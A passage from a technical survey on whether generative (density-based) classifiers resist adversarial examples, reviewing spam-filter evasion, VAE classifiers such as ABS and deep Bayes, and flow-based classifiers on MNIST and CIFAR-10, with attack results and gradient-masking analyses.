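The model is still excellent by average measures. It classifies 99.95% of inputs correctly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average difference between the log densities of two distributions, taken over samples from the first. The model underestimates the log density of class 0 by about 42 nats inside the ball, but only one input in 2,000 is a class-0 input from that region, so $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is about 0.02 nats. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is about 0.0005 nats. A fit this close would be extraordinary for an ordinary image model, whose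 negative log-likelihoods run to thousands of nats.

An attacker can defeat the model with a small perturbation. A class-0 input from the shell is at most 0.05 from the unit ball, while two random points in the shell are nearly 1.5 apart. Moving the input straight towards the origin takes it inside the ball, where the model predicts class 1 with near certainty, although the true class is still 0. This works for 99.9% of class-0 inputs, about half of all data. The move also raises the model's density $q(x)$ by a factor of about $1.5\times10^{13}$, so no rule that rejects low-density inputs can detect the attack.

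Even when a density model is good, most inputs in a class can lie near wrong inputs to which the model gives high density. Those wrong inputs can fill only a region of small volume, but in 1,000 dimensions, widening a region by 5% can multiply its volume by $10^{21}$, and the widened region can hold most of the class.

The Bayes-optimal classifier is robust in this counterexample, since it assigns the whole ball and shell to class 0 and class 1 hardly appears within a distance of 2. The model's one small error causes all of the weakness, which would disappear if the model were accurate at every point. If the estimated log density of every input with every label is within $\eta$ of the truth, the model agrees with the optimal classifier wherever the true log-odds exceed $2\eta$. Here $\eta$ is 42, so the true log-odds would have to exceed 84, but inside the ball they are only 11.5.

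Maximum-likelihood training optimizes the average log-likelihood, so it gives no such guarantee. Fetaya and colleagues add that this average depends little on the label. With ten classes, a model that ignores the label loses at most $\ln10\approx2.3$ nats per image, which is negligible compared with the thousands of nats needed to encode the pixels.

The counterexample rules out any general theorem that a small KL divergence implies robustness. It does not show that trained models fail in this way, which Fetaya and colleagues had to test separately. Gilmer and colleagues' result covers every classifier that makes errors on the spheres, whether or not it models the inputs, but does not establish what a density would reveal. Both results rely on the same growth of small regions in high dimensions.

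### Spam filters and false independence

Long before the work on images, spammers had exploited a density model that was simply wrong. Naive Bayes was the usual method for filtering email in the early 2000s. Its independence assumption makes the evidence add up word by word:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{spam}\mid x)}{p(\text{legitimate}\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(\text{spam})}{p(\text{legitimate})}+\sum_i\log\frac{p(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{p(x_i\mid\text{legitimate})}.$$

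Suppose a message contains five words that are each 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. They contribute $5\ln20\approx15$ to the sum. The spammer then appends 20 harmless words, each three times as common in legitimate mail, which contribute $-20\ln3\approx-22$. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and nothing else changes, the filter computes odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the message is legitimate, even though it still contains the whole sales pitch. Legitimate messages rarely contain all five suspicious words, whatever surrounds them, but a model that multiplies separate word probabilities cannot represent this.

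In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tested a naive Bayes spam filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Their simulated spammer knew the filter's parameters and could add up to 20 words to each message. The filter missed 94 spam messages without the attack and all 481 with it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

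Their remedy was to correct the density to allow for disguised spam. For each message, the new filter added up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. It missed 93 messages under the word-adding attack, about as many as before. But the correction assumed that the spammer's strategy was known and that the spammer was unaware of the change. In repeated play, the filter kept its advantage over plain naive Bayes, though play never reached an equilibrium.

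Lowd and Meek pointed out in *Adversarial Learning* that it is unrealistic to assume the spammer knows the filter perfectly. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they showed that spammers don't need perfect knowledge. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter (another name for logistic regression) on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled.

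A spammer with no access to the filter could compare published word frequencies in ordinary English with those in spam and choose the words with the highest ratio. With the best list for each filter, about 112 added words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and about 149 got half past the discriminative filter. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. If the spammer could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, 30 words were enough against either filter. Retraining the filters often helped in preliminary tests.

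The generative filter, naive Bayes, had no advantage. Both filters give each word one weight and differ only in how training sets the weights. The discriminative filter missed 31% less spam to begin with, but its weights were more extreme. On a scale where a total of −1 lets the median blocked message through, its most negative weight was −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes. Naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat for a spammer who had to guess the words, but a spammer who could find a filter's strongest words had more to gain against the discriminative one.

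Naive Bayes models every word in the message, as the argument about not ignoring the input recommends, so harmless words can count in the spammer's favour. The 100-feature Gaussian classifier also adds up a separate score for each feature. Its features really are independent and the classifier is optimal, but an attacker who can change all the features at once still defeats it. Words in email are not independent, so the filter also misjudges combinations of words that a better density model could recognise as spam.

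### What each argument assumes

Each result above holds only under certain conditions on the data, the model and the attacker. Someone who builds a classifier for photographs has to assume the attacker's norm and cannot inspect the true density. The conditions on the model are the hardest to meet, because the arguments for robustness hold only if the model is accurate on altered inputs, and ordinary test data contain few or no such inputs.

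| Argument | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| A density model cannot ignore parts of the input | Irrelevant features have the same distribution in every class, and the model has learned this |
| Class scores change slowly with distance | All classes measure distance in the same units, and the gap between classes is large in the attacker's norm |
| Adversarial inputs lie off the manifold | The model's density is accurate at the altered inputs as well as on typical data |
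| The optimal rule fails under $L_\infty$ attack | Many features each carry weak evidence, and the attacker can shift all of them at once |
| The optimal rule fails when covariances differ | One class varies far less than the other in some direction |
| Any classifier on the spheres has errors nearby | The error rate is above zero, and the data spread evenly over many dimensions |
| A near-perfect model makes confident errors | Only the average error of the density is small, and the dimension is high |
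| Harmless words offset suspicious ones | The model scores words separately, and the spammer can add words at little cost |

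## The first attack experiments: variational autoencoders on small images

The arguments above don't settle whether a network's learned density is accurate enough on altered images to make a classifier robust. In 2018 and 2019, three research groups tested this with variational autoencoders, mainly on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. Ordinary networks classify about 99% of these digits correctly, but small perturbations can make them misclassify nearly every one. All three groups reported large gains in robustness, but in 2020 a stronger attack almost completely eliminated one of these gains.

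### Analysis by Synthesis

Schott and colleagues named their classifier Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) because it classifies a digit by trying to reproduce it. They trained ten VAEs, one for each digit, each with a hidden code of only eight numbers. Given a new image, ABS searches for the code that lets each decoder reproduce it most closely, then picks the digit whose decoder came closest.

Normally a VAE's encoder would propose the code in a single pass. But the encoder is itself a neural network that small perturbations can mislead, so Schott and colleagues used the encoders only during training. At test time, ABS tries 8,000 random codes for each digit, keeps the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. The resulting score for digit $y$ is

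$$\ell_y^*(x)=\max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_y(z)-x\|_2^2-\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(z,\sigma_q I)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big]+C,$$

where $G_y(z)$ is the image that the decoder draws from code $z$, $\sigma$ is the assumed pixel noise, $\sigma_q$ is a fixed spread around the code and $C$ is a constant. The two terms play the same roles as in the ELBO. With ten digits, a single classification takes 80,000 trial codes and 500 gradient steps.

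The input image affects the score only through its Euclidean distance to an image the decoder can generate. A small change to the input therefore changes each score gradually, as the distance argument for robustness requires.

The last step turns the scores into probabilities with a modified softmax:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell_y^*(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c\big(e^{\alpha\ell_c^*(x)}+\eta\big)}.$$

Schott and colleagues fitted the scale $\alpha$ to the labels and chose the offset $\eta$ so that the median confidence on clean test images was 0.9. The offset evens out the probabilities far from the data without changing which digit ranks first, so it doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy.

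To test the offset, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a classifier was at least 90% confident that the image showed a particular digit. Both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one reached this confidence on unrecognisable images, but ABS did not assign high confidence to such images. Adding the same offset to an ordinary network's softmax did not help, presumably because its logits do not fall when an image is implausible.

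They also built Binary ABS, a version that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying. To improve accuracy, it multiplies each digit's score by a constant between 0.96 and 1.06, fitted to the training labels.

### ABS under attack

The main comparison was with an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues, then the most successful defence on MNIST. It was trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.3. Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each classifier and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Each cell below gives the median size of these perturbations, followed by the robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

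| Classifier | Clean accuracy | $L_2$, budget 1.5 | $L_\infty$, budget 0.3 | $L_0$, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Convolutional network, binarised input | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Madry and colleagues | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
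| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

ABS is clearly best under $L_2$, and both versions are far ahead under $L_0$. Under $L_\infty$, plain ABS loses almost all its accuracy. The decoder's noise model explains much of this pattern. ABS scores an image by the sum of squared pixel errors, so it resists changes that are small in total. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 lets the attacker shift all 784 pixels, which can move the image an $L_2$ distance of up to $0.3\times\sqrt{784}=8.4$, well over three times the median distance needed to fool ABS. Changing twelve pixels, even completely, moves the image by at most $\sqrt{12}\approx3.5$.

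Much of Binary ABS's $L_\infty$ result comes from rounding. Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white, so a shift of 0.3 cannot move them across the midpoint. An ordinary network with binarised input reaches 64% at this budget without any density model or adversarial training. Under $L_2$, rounding also helps the attacker, who can turn a black pixel fully white in the input to the VAEs by raising it just past 0.5, about half the change otherwise needed.

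The choice of budget also affects the comparison. At 0.3, the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues has 88% accuracy and Binary ABS has 77%. But the median perturbation, the size at which accuracy falls to 50%, is 0.34 for the Madry network and 0.44 for Binary ABS. The Madry network was trained against perturbations of up to 0.3 and apparently gained little robustness to larger ones. Schott and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured their model.

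### How good were the attacks?

The reliability of these numbers depends on the attacks used to obtain them. Schott and colleagues could not compute gradients for ABS directly because the model chooses its codes through a search, and they acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage. They instead estimated the gradients by changing one pixel at a time and recording how the output changed.

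They added attacks that need no gradients. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted labels. The Pointwise Attack, which was new, adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores as many pixels as it can without changing the label back. The Latent Descent attack, which was specific to ABS, finds the most likely wrong digit, takes that digit's best reconstruction of the image and moves the image 1% of the way towards it, repeating until the classifier errs. A final search then shrinks the perturbation.

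The value of trying many attacks was clearest for the rival network, from Madry and colleagues. A standard iterative $L_2$ attack with exact gradients left it at 88% accuracy, but the Boundary Attack reduced that to 37%. Madry and colleagues had reported a median $L_2$ distance above 5, while the Boundary Attack gave 1.4.

The three strongest attacks on plain ABS under $L_2$ had similar effects, leaving accuracy at 83%, 83% and 85%, and combining all attacks lowered it only to 80%. For binary ABS, however, the attack designed for ABS left accuracy at 97%, while a general-purpose attack with estimated gradients left it at 41%. An attack designed for a particular model is therefore not necessarily strong, and a better one might have lowered the figures for plain ABS too. The lower bound that Schott and colleagues derived for ABS, 0.69 on average, is too low to rule this out.

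Some qualitative evidence also favours ABS. Many of the altered digits that fooled it looked like something between the original digit and the one ABS mistook it for, whereas those that fooled the ordinary network looked almost identical to the originals.

ABS did not work well on photographs. In a preliminary experiment on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, its accuracy without any attack was only 54%. The amount of computation was another obstacle, since the method needs a separate VAE and a separate search for every class. Schott and colleagues suggested faster and better density models as a remedy, and in 2020 Ju and Wagner proposed an extension called E-ABS.

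### Deep Bayes

Li and colleagues developed a method called deep Bayes, which needs less computation, and studied how the structure of the model affects robustness. A VAE classifier has three variables: the input $x$, the label $y$ and the hidden code $z$. Their joint distribution can be factored in several ways, and Li and colleagues trained a classifier for each of seven factorizations.

| Name | Factorisation of $p(x,z,y)$ | Type |
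|---|---|---|
| GFZ | $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z,y)$ | Generative |
| GFY | $p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z,y)$ | Generative |
| GBZ | $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z)$ | Generative, bottleneck |
| GBY | $p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z)$ | Generative, bottleneck |
| DFX | $p(x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)$ | Discriminative |
| DFZ | $p(z)\,p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z,x)$ | Intermediate |
| DBX | $p(x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z)$ | Discriminative, bottleneck |

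In a bottleneck model, the input and the label are connected only through the code, so the code must contain all the information they share. In DFX and DBX, $p(x)$ is the same for every label and cancels when classes are compared with Bayes' rule, so the plausibility of the input doesn't affect these models' predictions. ABS has the same structure as GFY.

Where ABS searches for the single best code, deep Bayes averages over $K=10$ codes per class, drawn from the encoder:

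$$p(y_c\mid x)\approx\operatorname{softmax}_c\left[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x,z_c^k,y_c)}{q(z_c^k\mid x,y_c)}\right],\qquad z_c^k\sim q(z\mid x,y_c).$$

This is importance sampling, in which dividing by $q$ corrects for the fact that the encoder produces some codes more often than others. Classifying a digit takes 100 codes in total, compared with 80,000 for ABS, but the calculation again depends on an encoder that an attacker can target.

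The pure generative models, GFZ and GFY, stayed below 50% accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 task, so Li and colleagues used a two-class version with only aeroplanes and frogs. On clean images from this version, the generative models reached 89% to 92% accuracy and the discriminative ones 95% to 97%. The attacks started from 1,577 images that every model classified correctly.

The table below gives accuracy under white-box PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget. The Bayesian network in the first row is a discriminative network that averages its predictions over random dropout. Earlier work had found this kind of network more robust than a plain one.

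| Classifier | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.2 | MNIST, 0.3 | Two-class CIFAR, 0.05 | Two-class CIFAR, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 83.2% | 12.0% | 0.5% | 19.7% | 1.0% |
| DFX | 47.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| DFZ | 49.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DBX | 58.0% | 18.3% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| GFZ | 86.7% | 37.7% | 7.7% | 67.7% | 21.7% |
| GFY | 79.7% | 27.4% | 5.6% | 67.9% | 25.8% |
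| GBY | 86.7% | 35.9% | 9.0% | 67.3% | 25.7% |
| GBZ | 85.1% | 57.4% | 32.5% | 83.9% | 67.4% |

The generative models do better than the discriminative ones at most budgets, and by a wide margin on the photographs. On MNIST, the lead is small at the lowest budget, where the Bayesian network does about as well, and it nearly disappears at 0.3 for every generative model except GBZ. Since DFX, DFZ and DBX also use random codes, randomness alone does not explain the gap.

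GBZ stands out, but other attacks reduce its lead considerably. The momentum iterative method is a variant of PGD that accumulates gradients from earlier steps. At 0.3 on MNIST, GBZ's accuracy was 32.5% under PGD but only 5.6% under the momentum method, in line with the other generative models or below them. Much of its apparent robustness to PGD on MNIST was therefore a failure of the attack. On two-class CIFAR at 0.1, GBZ fell from 67.4% to 40.4% but stayed well ahead of the other models.

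### Checks for gradient masking

Li and colleagues looked for a standard symptom of masking by running black-box attacks to see whether they beat white-box PGD.

The first, SPSA, estimates gradients from the logits for thousands of randomly perturbed copies of the image. On a sample of 1,000 digits at a budget of 0.3, the generative models kept 56% to 79% accuracy against SPSA but 2% to 30% against white-box PGD. On two-class CIFAR at a budget of 0.05, they kept 95% to 96% against SPSA and 67% to 84% against PGD.

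Li and colleagues also trained substitute networks to imitate each classifier and attacked the substitutes. On MNIST, the generative models' accuracy on the transferred PGD examples was 49% to 53% when the substitute had learned from the classifier's probabilities on the training data, and 56% to 69% when it had seen only labels. Both attacks were again much weaker than the white-box attack, and they concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the models' robustness.

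This conclusion was too strong, as some of their own additional results show. The substitutes were ordinary convolutional networks, and adversarial examples transfer poorly from discriminative classifiers to generative ones. On MNIST, examples built against DFX left the generative models with 61% to 67% accuracy, whereas those built against GFZ left the other three generative models with 18% to 29%. A second VAE classifier would have been a far better substitute. Examples made for GFZ reduced GBZ's accuracy to 28.6%, slightly below the 32.5% that PGD achieved by attacking GBZ directly. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure covers only images on which the attack had already fooled GFZ, but a transferred attack that matches a white-box one is close to the symptom they were looking for.

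The original attack was also weak because it did not account for the randomness of the sampled codes. When Li and colleagues rewrote PGD to do so, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.2 fell from 57.4% to 35.5% for GBZ and from 35.9% to 22.0% for GBY.

### Detectors that share the classifier's density

Li and colleagues call their two density thresholds marginal detection, which uses $p(x)$, and logit detection, which uses the joint density of the image and its predicted label. Divergence detection, their check on the predicted probabilities, usually measures the distance from the class average by KL divergence and also works for discriminative models. They set every threshold to reject 5% of clean training images.

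Against PGD that ignored the detectors, marginal detection caught 84% to 98% of successful attacks on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. On two-class CIFAR at a budget of 0.1, it caught only 8% to 14%, hardly more than the 5% of clean images it rejects by design. Divergence detection caught 37% to 44% of the same CIFAR attacks. Li and colleagues attribute the weak CIFAR results to their decoders' pixel-by-pixel squared error, which is poorly suited to photographs.

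They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The new attack lowers the probability of the true class and adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, whenever the input exceeds the rejection threshold. A larger $\lambda$ shifts the attack toward evading the detector and away from fooling the classifier. The table below shows the results for GBZ with logit detection on MNIST at a budget of 0.2. The last column, the share of all images that are misclassified but not rejected, can be calculated from the other two.

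| Weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that an attacker cannot defeat the classifier and the detector together, because doing better against one means doing worse against the other. But an attacker who wants undetected errors can choose the $\lambda$ that produces the most of them, and they are almost four times as common with $\lambda=1$ as with $\lambda=0$. Choosing the best $\lambda$ separately for each image would work at least as well.

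On the photographs there was hardly any trade-off. With a budget of 0.1, accuracy was around 60% for GBZ and 30% for GBY, while logit detection rates were only about 6% and 1%. Changing $\lambda$ by a factor of 100,000 made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suspect that the attack always found the same hole, a region near the data to which the model wrongly gives high density. The model's fit was far from perfect, and Fetaya and colleagues' counterexample shows that such regions can exist even when the average fit is almost perfect.

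### Rejection with a Gaussian-mixture autoencoder

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, relied on rejection even more heavily. They trained one autoencoder for all classes and gave each class its own Gaussian in the space of codes. With encoder $f$, decoder $g$, class centre $\mu_y$ and random noise $\epsilon$, the training loss is

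$$\|x-g(f(x)+\epsilon)\|^2+\alpha\,\|f(x)-\mu_y\|^2.$$

The first term trains the decoder to reproduce the image, and the second pulls the image's code towards the centre of the correct class. To classify an image, the model encodes it once and picks the class with the nearest centre. The method is a hybrid because the label comes from a feed-forward encoder, which is as vulnerable to perturbations as any other network, and the density is used only to decide whether to reject the image.

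It rejects an image if the Mahalanobis distance from its code to the nearest centre is too large, or if the reconstruction differs too much from the input. The two tests are meant to be hard for an attacker to pass together. Suppose a slightly altered 2 receives a code near the centre for 6. The decoder will then output a 6, which looks nothing like the input, so the image fails the second test. To succeed, an attacker needs a code close to the wrong centre that still decodes to the original digit.

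This works only if the reconstructions are sharp. Ghosh and colleagues fixed the amount of noise in the codes, because an ordinary VAE, which learns the noise level, tends to produce blurry images. Blur raises the reconstruction error of normal inputs, so the threshold has to be looser. With a learned noise level, the model rejected far fewer adversarial examples.

The model classified 98.0% of clean MNIST images correctly and 0.2% incorrectly, and rejected 1.8%. On SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, it classified 92.8% correctly and 4.6% incorrectly. Under the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, it misclassified at most 3.9% of images at any perturbation budget, because larger perturbations led to more rejections. These attacks targeted only the encoder.

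Ghosh and colleagues also tried an attack with access to the decoder and both thresholds. They took 100 images from each of ten classes on MNIST and SVHN and tried to turn each into every other class, making 9,000 attempts per dataset. None succeeded, but it is hard to believe that the model is that robust. On SVHN it accepts and misclassifies 4.6% of clean images, so about 46 of the 1,000 starting images should have been errors before any attack, unless the sample excluded them. More likely, the attack optimised its objective poorly.

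Rejecting an image also inconveniences the user, and causing a rejection may be enough for an attacker. Ghosh and colleagues therefore ran a search like that of ABS on rejected images. It starts from every class centre, looks for the code whose decoded image is closest to the input, and takes the class nearest to that code. The search recovered the right label for 97% of MNIST images attacked with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.06 and for 87% at 0.30. It also correctly classified 110 of the 181 rejected clean digits. But the attacks in this test targeted the encoder, not the search.

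### The 2020 re-evaluation of deep Bayes

To handle all ten classes of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues had trained the deep Bayes VAEs on the internal features of VGG16, a discriminative convolutional network with 93.6% accuracy, instead of on pixels. Distances between such features match human judgements of similarity better than distances between pixels do. The combined classifiers had clean accuracy of around 90% and withstood the standard $L_\infty$ attacks much better than VGG16 alone. Generative classifiers trained on features from the ninth convolutional layer did best, but those trained on features from a later layer were no more robust than the discriminative DBX.

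These models estimate the density of features that an undefended network computes, so an attacker who can control the features can also control their density. Li and colleagues warned that an attacker with access to the whole system might do this.

Tramèr and colleagues tested deep Bayes in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Their target on CIFAR-10 was presumably one of these combined classifiers, since the pixel-based versions could not handle ten classes. They found that the class scores were the sum of four loss terms, only one of which had much influence. Earlier attacks had optimised all four terms together and failed even with large perturbations. Attacking only the influential term was simpler and often succeeded.

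To evade the detector as well, the attack altered the input until its class scores matched those of a clean image from a different class. The scores then looked normal for the wrong class, which gave the divergence test nothing unusual to detect. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the combined accuracy of the classifier and detector to 1%.

The attack needed no new technique, only gradient descent with a suitable loss. Li and colleagues' checks for masking missed this weakness because they compared the white-box attack only with weaker attacks, not with a white-box attack that used a better objective. The re-evaluation did not cover ABS or the Gaussian-mixture autoencoder, although Wieland Brendel worked on both the re-evaluation and ABS. The figures for those two models therefore still rest mostly on their creators' own attacks.

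### Undefended and adversarially trained rivals

Li and colleagues compared their models with Bayesian networks, discriminative VAEs and VGG16, none of which used adversarial training. Their evidence therefore supports only the claim that generative classifiers are more robust than undefended networks. This claim has held so far for the small pixel-based models, although the later attacks in the same study narrowed the gap.

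Deep Bayes is much less robust than adversarially trained networks. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, its generative models kept 2% to 30% accuracy under PGD alone, while Madry and colleagues' network kept 88% under all the $L_\infty$ attacks that Schott and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, the 2020 attack left deep Bayes with 1% accuracy, while Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for adversarial training at practically the same budget.

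Only ABS has been shown to outperform an adversarially trained network, and mainly under $L_2$ and $L_0$ perturbations, which that network was not trained to resist. Schott and colleagues did not include a network trained on $L_2$ perturbations, so their comparison does not show whether ABS would beat adversarial training aimed at the same threat. The advantage of ABS is that a single model, trained without any attacks, resists both kinds of perturbation. Resisting $L_\infty$ perturbations as well required the rounding step, which suits black-and-white digits and halved accuracy under $L_2$.

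## Attack experiments on natural images with flows, energy-based and score-based models

Neither ABS nor the pixel-based versions of deep Bayes could classify all ten classes of CIFAR-10 with useful accuracy, so after the experiments on digits it was still unknown how a generative classifier of photographs would behave under attack. From 2019 on, several groups built such classifiers from normalizing flows, energy-based models and score-based models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. Accuracy on clean photographs rose from 57% to 95%, but robustness did not rise with it. Part of the reason is that the training objective hardly depends on whether the model gets the class right.

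### What maximum likelihood rewards

A density model can also serve as a compression scheme, because an image with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode. Researchers usually divide this cost by the number of pixel values and report bits per dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at 3.5 bits per dimension it costs about 10,750 bits. Naming one of ten classes costs at most $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the sum of the two costs:

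$$-\log_2 p(x,y)=-\log_2 p(x)-\log_2 p(y\mid x).$$

Compared with a perfect classifier, a model that gives every class the same probability loses only 3.3 bits, or 0.001 bits per dimension, which is too little to show up in results published to two decimal places. A model that makes a confident mistake can lose any number of bits, so ignoring the label may be safer. Fetaya and colleagues use this argument to explain why strong generative models can be poor classifiers.

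The same imbalance makes a wrong label hard to detect. A ten-class model assigns 99.999% probability to the right label if that class makes the image about a million times as likely as any other class does, which is a lead of 20 bits. The CIFAR-10 detector of Fetaya and colleagues rejected images whose negative log-likelihood exceeded 4.0 bits per dimension, about 1,400 bits per image above the average for their models. Pairing an image with the wrong label therefore uses up less than 2% of this margin, so the pairing is not an outlier even under a model that classifies the image confidently and correctly.

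### Flows that can classify photographs

Fetaya and colleagues adapted Glow, a normalizing flow for images, by giving each class its own Gaussian in the flow's output space. Trained on likelihood alone, the model classified 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images.

Two changes raised the accuracy. The first added a classification loss and divided the likelihood loss by the number of pixel values, so that on CIFAR-10 the label counted about 3,000 times as much as before. Accuracy rose to 83.2%, and the number of bits needed to encode an image rose from 3.47 to 3.54 per dimension. The second change reserved a few of the flow's output dimensions for the class and trained them as ordinary logits, which gave 84.0% accuracy at 3.53 bits per dimension. Both models need roughly 200 more bits to encode each image but gain at most 3.3 bits of label information, so the less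 accurate original model still has the higher likelihood.

The conflict between likelihood and accuracy was sharper in PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model. It classified 25.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 3.05 bits per dimension. Giving the label a large weight in the loss raised accuracy to 85.8% but worsened the likelihood to 3.34 bits per dimension. Fetaya and colleagues also tried replacing the Gaussians with heavier-tailed distributions, softening the labels, and combining the flow with a generative adversarial network, but none of these helped much.

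### Attacks on the classifier and detector together

Each flow also served as a detector with a fixed threshold. The MNIST threshold accepted every clean test digit. The CIFAR-10 threshold rejected 21.4% of clean test photographs, so it should have been hard to evade.

Fetaya and colleagues used two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients to find a small $L_2$ change that alters the label. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, starts from an image with a wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps while keeping the label wrong.

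Each attack also had a version that targeted the detector. The Carlini–Wagner version added a penalty for images beyond the rejection threshold. The modified Boundary Attack treated "rejected" as an eleventh class and started from a real image of the target class, since the detector would reject a random starting image. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier without detection, first for the reweighted model and then for the one with reserved dimensions. The $L_2$ budget was 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255, or about 0.13, on CIFAR-10.

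| Dataset and attack | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0% / 1% | 17% / 14% |
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 43% / 36% | 0% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0% / 0% | 6% / 3% |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 67% / 72% | 100% / 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the black-box modified Boundary Attack succeeded every time, within a perturbation budget about a quarter of the 0.5 common for this dataset. The white-box, gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded in at most 6% of cases, so the system would have seemed robust if tested with that attack alone. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a standard symptom of gradient masking. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues, who reported similar robustness against Carlini–Wagner on two-class CIFAR, did not try the Boundary Attack.

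The 0% on MNIST understates how vulnerable the flows are. The simpler Boundary Attack, which ignored the detector, produced undetected errors on 43% and 36% of the digits at the same budget. The modified attack missed these adversarial examples, apparently because it could not cross the region of rejected images between two digits. The flows were not robust as plain classifiers either. Attacks that ignored the detector fooled them on 80% to 100% of digits, whereas ABS kept 80% accuracy at this budget without rejecting anything, so an exact likelihood evidently does not explain the robustness of ABS.

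The path the Boundary Attack takes may explain why the two datasets differed. Fetaya and colleagues linearly blended pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions and computed the likelihood of each blend. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two real images, and every blend passed the detector for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed for all 1,179 pairs, and blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs. An attacker could therefore move from a picture of a frog to one of a ship without being detected. Such models can also assign high likelihoods to images from other datasets.

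### Digits on photographic backgrounds

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways, including colour, the difficulty of the classes and the accuracy of the models. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the important difference was how much of the image the class determines. Most pixels in an MNIST image are easy to predict once one knows that it shows a 3, but most of the variation in photographs, such as a cat's position, its pose and the background, is unrelated to the class.

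To test this, they replaced the black background of each MNIST digit with a grayscale CIFAR-10 image. The digit still occupied the same pixels, so the classes were as easy to tell apart as before, but the model now had to account for the background too. They controlled the amount of background detail by blurring, and trained a reweighted flow on each version.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
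|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on heavily blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on unblurred backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With unblurred backgrounds, accuracy stayed at 98%, but interpolations between two images were no longer less likely than the images themselves, which matches the CIFAR-10 result.

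Adding variation unrelated to the class was enough to produce the failure. A classifier with 98% accuracy also showed it, which is good evidence that low accuracy is not the cause. Hard classes and colour do not explain it either, because the digits were as distinct as before and the backgrounds were gray.

The experiment provides less evidence about adversarial robustness, because Fetaya and colleagues report likelihoods of blended images on the new dataset but no attacks. The link between a flawed likelihood and a vulnerable classifier therefore still depends on the comparison between MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also show interpolations only for the unblurred version, so it is unclear how much background detail causes the failure and whether it sets in gradually. Their conclusion that density modeling by likelihood and robust classification may be fundamentally at odds goes further than this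 one experiment can support, but it leads to the prediction that a model whose likelihood handled photographs properly should be harder to fool.

### Invertible classifiers on ImageNet

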